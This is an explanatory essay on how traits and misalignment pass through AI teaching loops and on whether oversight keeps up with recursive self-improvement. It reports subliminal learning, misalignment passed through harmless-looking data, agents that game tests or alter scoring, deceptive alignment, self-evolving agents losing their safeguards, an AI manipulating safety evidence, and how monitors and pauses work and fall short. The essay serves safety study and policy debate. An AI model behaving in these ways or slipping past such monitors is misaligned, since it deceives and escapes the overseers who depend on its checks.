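A student can learn things from its teacher that nobody meant to teach. If it then teaches other students, it may pass these on, along with any gaps and errors that the teaching introduced.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can take on another model's preferences by training on data that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

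1. The teacher, a language model with an instruction to love a certain animal, continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student about its preferences with 50 different questions.

In the wolf experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The student mentioned them in up to 50.4% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), depending on the training settings. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

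Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote program code or reasoning traces. The effect also extended beyond harmless preferences. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or unsafe answers, became misaligned too.

The numbers carry a faint trace of the teacher's instruction, not a secret message. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that the instruction leaves this trace by making some replies slightly more likely than others. Suppose each list pushes the student towards wolves by 0.05 on average, with a random variation of 1. A single list has no noticeable effect, but 10,000 lists push by 500 in total, while the random variation adds up to only about 100.

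In some models, the trace lies mostly in which numbers the teacher uses most often. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often it came first in the teacher's replies. In small models from the Pythia family, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in models from the OLMo family.

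### Why the starting weights matter

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues proved part of the reason. In simplified form, let δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

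$$\Delta = \alpha J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \alpha\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change alters the outputs on that input at all, the step points partly in the same direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product can be positive or negative.

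The proof covers only one small training step, and a training run takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds for a whole run. They gave a digit-reading network three additional outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read MNIST digits with its ten normal outputs. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of real digits correctly without having trained on any, compared with 10% for guessing.

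In 78% of steps, the student's update had a very small component in the direction of better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well but read digits only at the level of chance. This works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a single direction in the model's internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its activations in a certain direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

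### Where the transfer fails

Most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a trait between different models failed. Nief and colleagues found further limits, mostly using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The transfer was weak with very small or very large add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Llama 3.1 did not pick up preferences.

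One of these limits turned out to depend on the training settings. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that transfer worked with every size of add-on and with training of all the weights. Transfer required a suitable step size and, for training all the weights, up to a million lists instead of 10,000.

Transfer does not require shared starting weights either. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with teachers that resembled them to different degrees. In the table, a run counts as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. The last column shows the median rise in that probability among those runs, in percentage points.

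| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore still occurs between unrelated models but is usually tiny. Ordinary text may pass on more than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a positive attitude towards Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. The effect also occurs in models that process images, though *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its strength varies with the model and the preference.

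The limits offer little protection in a chain where each model teaches the next, because successive models from one developer often share a base model, and traits pass most easily between models that do.

### Misbehaviour through harmless answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes everything itself and the teacher only grades it, which might make it safer than training on a teacher's text. Askin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained teachers on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then trained students on harmless prompts in one of three ways, and the researchers filtered harmful answers out of any text the teachers wrote. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were misaligned but coherent. The rate was 6.7% before any of this training and 83.3% for the teachers.

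| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On the everyday prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did. With another model, removing harmful student attempts before each update did not change the final rate of misalignment.

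Mathematics problems passed on much less of the teacher's misalignment, even though there were six times as many of them, but they still passed on some. In one test, the students trained on correct reference solutions, and the misaligned teacher contributed only its probabilities for each token. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Inspecting the text could not have revealed the problem, because the solutions were correct.

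These experiments used teachers with severe faults. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the fault. In Qwen2.5, transfer grew continuously with the strength of the fault, up to a ratio of 0.61. In Llama-2, it began abruptly once the fault passed a threshold, and the ratio never exceeded 0.32.

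Askin and colleagues also gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, and all three methods brought the students almost back to their original behaviour.

### Ten generations of owls

All these experiments stop after one round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggested investigating whether such traits last over several rounds. A month later, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported an answer in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter, had it write lists for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

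The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, averaged over three chains. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first student, each generation kept about 90% of its teacher's rate. If every generation had lost as large a share as the first student did, the tenth would have mentioned owls in only about 0.3% of answers. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears.

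A student could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were shifted in the first model's direction. Adding one of these shifts to the untrained model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.

These chains were favourable cases. The share of lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% depending on the teacher, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because their first models had high pass rates. In another chain, whose first model wrote mostly words instead of numbers, hardly anything passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

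A trait that grows is more worrying than one that fades. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and a superstitious belief in luck, would grow over repeated cycles of training. In this study, the training text showed the trait openly. When each new model started from the original weights and imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 runs, it grew clearly in only 12. Growth also depended on small details of training. The belief in luck grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when it trained on 26. Where traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up producing mostly emojis.

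The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues trained each model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When each model also started from its predecessor's weights, the trait reliably grew. Restarting from the original weights prevented this in nearly all settings. The set-up itself partly produces the growth, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the predecessor's answers from the original model's. But the result suggests that loops like A-Evolve-Training, which restarted from the same base model every round, are less likely to amplify a trait than loops that keep training the same weights.

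### A bell curve that shrinks

Repeatedly training models on data generated by earlier models can also lose what the earlier models knew. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases disappear first, and later models produce a narrow and distorted version of the original data.

A bell curve is the simplest example. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers, fit a new bell curve to them, draw the next 100 numbers from that curve, and repeat. The usual fit takes the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since that mean always sits in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too small, by 1% of the variance on average. After n rounds, the expected variance is

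$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^n$$

which is about 37% after 100 rounds. Meanwhile the centre of the curve has typically wandered by 0.8 of the original standard deviation, because each sample's mean is a little off and nothing pulls it back. Larger samples slow the process down:

| Numbers drawn per round | Expected variance after 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
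| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The standard statistical correction for the 1% is to divide by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance at 1, but the typical chain still narrows. After 100 rounds, half of all chains would be below about 36% of their starting variance, while a few extremely wide ones keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance of a chain eventually shrinks to zero.

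A teaching loop can lose rare facts. If one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If the sample does leave it out, a model that learns only from that sample can't recover the fact, and neither can later models that learn only from that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. The later models still learned part of the task, but they predicted real articles less well. Over the generations, their text became more typical, but they also produced some passages that the first model would never have written. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

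### Keeping the real data

The bell curve loses information because each new sample replaces the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually add new data to what they already have. It compares replacing data with adding to it in linear models, where the error can be calculated exactly or given an upper limit.

If every generation trains only on the latest data, each adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all the data accumulates, the output of generation i makes up about 1/i of the collection, and its contribution to the error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. This limit depends on keeping the old data, not only on having more data. If developers replace the data every time but generate more in each round, the contributions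 shrink only to 1/i, and their sum has no limit. The table shows approximate error, with the first model's error as 1.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever more data | Accumulate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Experiments with small language models trained on simple children's stories were consistent with this. Replacing the stories made every later generation worse, while accumulating them kept the loss steady or lowered it. For a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. Its pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details like glasses disappeared.

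Even if accumulating data limits the damage, the synthetic data that builds up can leave the last model worse than one trained on the real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes. Other remedies limit the share of synthetic data or, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes, add new real data in each round.

Unlike these experiments, most teaching loops select what the student trains on. A program that checks answers adds outside information in every round, which the bell curve never gets. But it can keep answers correct while they become less varied. In the SOAR experiments, teachers with a difficulty reward wrote increasingly similar exercises, and a check for correct answers would have accepted even exact copies of a good exercise.

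### An outer loop that changes the task

A learner can improve its score by getting better at its task or by making the task easier. A news recommender, for example, can learn to predict what its readers will click, or it can make its readers more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding an outer loop can lead a learner to make its task easier in this way, even if its reward stays the same.

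In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. The agent learns only from its immediate reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face next. Cooperation is undesirable here because it stands for a recommender that changes its readers to make them easier to predict later.

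Without an outer loop, agents trained with a standard method almost always defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer loop, many agents in large populations cooperated. This method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their settings. Cooperation spread because the outer loop compares agents after they have influenced their own situation. An agent that has been cooperating is more likely to be in the better row of the table, so it scores higher and gets copied.

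Each agent's strategy was a single number, the basis for its probability of defecting. The agents could not plan, so selection alone can produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. The ten optimizers that trained one another went through a similar process of competition and replacement, but nobody has tested them for this effect.

In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate faster and changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop changed those interests more than equally accurate ones without it.

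Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a sacrifice went to a different learner. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service. One ordinary learning method without an outer loop also kept cooperating in three out of five runs, so outer loops are not the only cause.

### When a teacher gains from a setback

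By the same argument, a teacher rewarded for measured progress could gain from a student that starts low, depending on how the reward counts setbacks. The table shows what a teacher would earn under four rules if its student fell from 75% to 50% on a test and then recovered.

| Reward | Fall | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Change in score, ignoring falls | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
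| Size of the change, whether up or down | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Rises as a share of the remaining gap, falls in full | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

The first rule is the only one under which a teacher gains nothing when a student forgets and relearns. Under the other three, a teacher could repeat that cycle endlessly and earn more reward than by teaching the student once, in a way that lasts.

Researchers have used rules like the last two. Matiisen and colleagues chose tasks by the absolute slope of the learning curve, and Macina and colleagues rewarded tutors for the share of the remaining gap they closed. The tutors' student had fixed weights, so a tutor could not make it worse for the next conversation. The same reward would be riskier in a chain, where changes to the student last.

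SOAR avoids most of this problem because it usually discards the trained students. But promoting a student makes further reward harder to earn, so a teacher might earn more over a long run by keeping its student just below the promotion threshold. SOAR's updates don't encourage this, because they only compare sets of exercises within a cycle. An outer loop that selected whole teachers by their total reward could encourage it.

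A teacher that can influence the test has a simpler option, which is to make the test easy. Some of these shortcuts have already appeared in experiments:

| Shortcut | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Giving the student the answer | Observed in trained tutors |
| Copying the reference problem | Observed in *CompassPlay* |
| Training on the test or altering its scoring | Observed in PostTrainBench, with agents that nobody had rewarded for teaching |
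| Changing the data that the learner meets later | Observed in small artificial tests |
| Holding a student back to reward its recovery | No known case |

### Goals that nobody chose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns that training might produce what it calls a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal could differ from the one the developers trained it for.

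Training rewards behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent trained in mazes where the exit is always green would earn the same reward whether it was looking for exits or for green things. The difference would show only in a maze with a green wall. Likewise, a teacher might aim to make students more capable or merely to raise their scores on a certain kind of test, and it would earn the same reward either way as long as capability and scores rise together.

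In the most serious case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system understands that it is in training and behaves as its developers want so that training won't change its goal. That would require far more understanding than the systems in Krueger's tests had.

The question matters more for learned learning rules because they keep shaping other systems after their own training ends. They can also develop behavior that nobody intended, as when VeLO lets the loss stall or rise midway through a run, which it may do. Neither this behavior nor the experiments on hidden incentives show that an optimizer represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it.

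Research on emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn something much broader than its training examples. Askin and colleagues describe how a model trained only to write insecure code may also endorse extremist politics or AI domination of people. In their own tests, they found that such misalignment spreads more to requests of the same kind, such as other requests for advice, than to requests on the same topic. These results are evidence of a broad change in behaviour, but they don't show that the model pursues a goal of its own.

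### Agents that lose their safety training

An agent can become less safe without gaining a new goal. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents that improve themselves can drift away from their original safeguards. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists four ways this happens: through changes to the model's weights, its accumulated memory, its tools and its way of organising work. Training on their own output made agents refuse fewer harmful requests. Stored experience could also contain unsafe habits that overrode the original rules.

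*Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests three causes. Developers usually add safety training late, and it may be too shallow to survive further changes. Agents trust outside material and their own past experience too much. And each round of feedback may strengthen their focus on completing the task, until they neglect the limits on how to do it. The study did not test these hypotheses separately.

Selection could have the same effect. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores on programming tasks, so a change that makes an agent more willing to follow harmful requests could survive if it doesn't lower that score. To catch such changes, the loop would have to test refusals as well.

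The damage may be reversible, since Askin and colleagues restored misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher. Developers could do the same in a loop only if they had kept a version from before the drift began. They would also have to notice the drift, which is hard if the trait shows only under certain prompts, as it did in the tenth generation of models with a preference for owls.

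## Can oversight keep up with a faster loop?

Checking a model thoroughly for inherited faults takes time. If new models arrive faster but the checks don't speed up, models will help build their successors before anyone has finished checking them.

### Sixty-day checks

Suppose a thorough check takes 60 days and a single team checks one model at a time. Generation 1 arrives after 180 days of development, and the next three follow after gaps of 90, 45 and 22 days.

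| Generation | Arrives on day | Check starts | Check ends | Days from arrival to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 270 | 270 | 330 | 60 |
| 3 | 315 | 330 | 390 | 75 |
| 4 | 337 | 390 | 450 | 113 |

The team finishes checking generation 1 a month before generation 2 arrives. From generation 3 on, the checks fall behind. Generation 3 arrives 15 days before the team finishes checking generation 2, which helped to build it. A second team could start checking generation 3 at once, but it wouldn't finish until day 375, 38 days after generation 4 arrives.

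If the check on generation 2 finds a fault on day 330, generation 3 may have inherited it. Rebuilding generations 2 and 3 from generation 1 would take another 135 days at the original pace. The developer could try to repair generation 3 instead, but would then have to check the repair.

The developer could also wait for each result before letting a model work on its successor. If all other work on the successor stops in the meantime, the gaps grow to 150, 105 and 82 days, and generation 4 arrives on day 517 instead of day 337. Progress still accelerates, but no gap can be shorter than 60 days.

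These numbers are invented, but real checks can take even longer. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An 11-week check that started when the July model was ready would have ended at about the time the third model was finished.

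### When AI does the checking

AI could speed up the checks too. If it does 50 days of a 60-day check ten times faster, the check takes 15 days, which fits within the 22-day gap before generation 4. But if the gaps keep halving, generation 5 arrives 11 days later and the checks fall behind again. This one speed-up therefore lets the checks keep up for two more generations. To keep up for longer, they have to keep getting faster, including the ten days of work that people still do.

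Anthropic already relies on automated checks to oversee its internal AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor examined every action before it was carried out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, so people see a serious case only if the automated review rates it as serious.

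AI can match people at some checks. Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that finds as many ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This kind of check suits automation because an attempt to get past a safeguard either works or fails. It is much harder to test whether a model has a hidden preference.

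An AI checker may also share the faults it is looking for. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. This is a particular risk when the checker and the model come from the same chain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that an AI system could manipulate the evidence used in safety decisions. Once AI automates research, it may also do much of the analysis on which those decisions depend, so developers should consider whether such manipulation has occurred.

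### What the companies' thresholds require

Some AI companies have described in advance how much AI self-improvement would call for extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI may release such a model only with sufficient safeguards. A model is at the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

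The speed test for the Critical level would come late, because with a new generation every four weeks, several would arrive before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted for months. Even a 60-day check would span two generations. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that the framework never defines which safeguards are good enough for the Critical level, and that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when Axios reported that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

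Anthropic would reach its threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It could also reach the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration". For that, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over three or more model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

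Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Since July 2026, the policy has excluded cases where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress stays steady because improvements are getting harder to find, so steady progress like Google DeepMind's would not count.

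Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, strengthen security and test Claude's alignment systematically. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including making a strong argument that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but it won't commit to meeting that standard alone.

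Anthropic does promise that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make such an argument or loses the lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its closest competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing outside the two promised cases.

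GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions went further by committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### A threshold met by forecast

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for AI research. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

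A forecast can warn of an acceleration before the faster models exist, whereas test scores show it only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's forecast, since the company has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

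In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

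In its wider investigation, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from these findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

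This is stronger evidence than a company's own account, because an outside organisation examined internal data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgment on the cause. A single rise in the rate of progress could also reflect either a lasting acceleration or a one-time jump to a higher speed.

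### Two pauses at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company also introduced new monitoring, which adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

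In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Deciding to stop a run may take much longer than stopping it. Under the August rules, described by Fortune (2026), the monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run. Together, the two steps can take an hour, which is about 100 times as long as the stop itself and enough time for an AI agent to do a great deal.

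The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. But both pauses were short and followed specific security concerns. Waiting two or three months before using each much stronger model would be far more expensive, and a company would have to wait even when nothing had gone wrong.

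### Proposals to slow the loop

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes the argument that progress would still seem fast and that people must use the extra time wisely.

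Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

In the example with four generations, a 60-day wait leaves just enough time for each check. A 90-day wait would leave a month to respond to the results, but generation 4 would arrive on day 607. The law would also have to define "much stronger", or a developer could avoid the wait by making ten improvements of 10% each, which together make a model 2.6 times as good. Comparing each model with the last one that passed a full check would prevent this.

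Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's first filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Industry-wide measures would require a way to verify that competitors are waiting too. Training runs are large, which makes them easier to detect, but a company could use a new model for internal research without announcing it.

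In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), RAND researchers Sarma, Steratore and colleagues look for policy options that would work well across a range of plausible paths for AI development. This approach makes sense when estimates can't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. They also warn that AI research agents already have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of an agent could subtly influence later systems. Tighter access controls would help against this even if progress never accelerated again. But regulators trying to time a waiting period would need figures that companies do not systematically report, such as how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments.

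### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern has a real basis. Large companies can more easily afford assessments and resident evaluators, and a compulsory wait could protect firms that already have strong products. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the plan.

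But a rule can be right even if its supporters benefit from it, and a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mostly restrict the leading companies. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Whether the plan would protect large companies therefore depends on details such as who is exempt, who chooses the evaluators and whether competitors may catch up during a wait.

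In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismisses as "nonsense" the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He points out that self-improving programs have existed for decades, and that real recursive self-improvement would also require better hardware and exhaustive tests in the real world.

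Most of the round-by-round experiments support some of this scepticism, since their gains soon shrank. Slow real-world tests would also limit the pace. But oversight can fall behind without a fully autonomous loop. At Anthropic, people remained in control, and METR found that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant. Bentley's demand for exhaustive tests is also a reason to allow time for them, because a developer under competitive pressure may skip tests that a loop can continue without.

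Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people instead of replacing them. Developers would test how well models collaborate on choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, then train them to do better on those tests. People would also learn from the work. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than pursuing full autonomy, because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer, because people could steer each step.

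Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. METR's findings fit the claim that collaboration can be fast, but they also mean collaboration alone doesn't solve the timing problem. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. The human share of the work would then become the slowest part of each round, and companies would be tempted to remove it just when it mattered most for oversight.

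### Facts and values

Better data could settle some of these disagreements, including how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI, whether it will continue, and whether automated checks find the faults that matter. Researchers could test the checks by planting hidden faults in models and measuring how many a checker from the same model family finds, and how long it takes. Whether a company makes the world less safe by slowing down alone is also partly a question of fact, but it is harder to test because it depends on how competitors respond.

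Even if everyone agreed that 60-day waits would delay generation 4 by 180 days and reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, they could still disagree about whether the lower risk is worth half a year's delay to new medicines, and about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the pursuit of AI that can improve autonomously probably the worst idea in human history. OpenAI values the goal, partly because an automated researcher could also work on safety, but it acknowledges that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

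The Meta proposal also rests on a value judgment. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decisions. They contrast this with the view that, once AI spreads through the galaxy, humans need not play a big role and can be proud to have been part of the process. Evidence that autonomous AI was perfectly safe would remove one of their reasons for collaboration, but it wouldn't settle whether people should give up making decisions.
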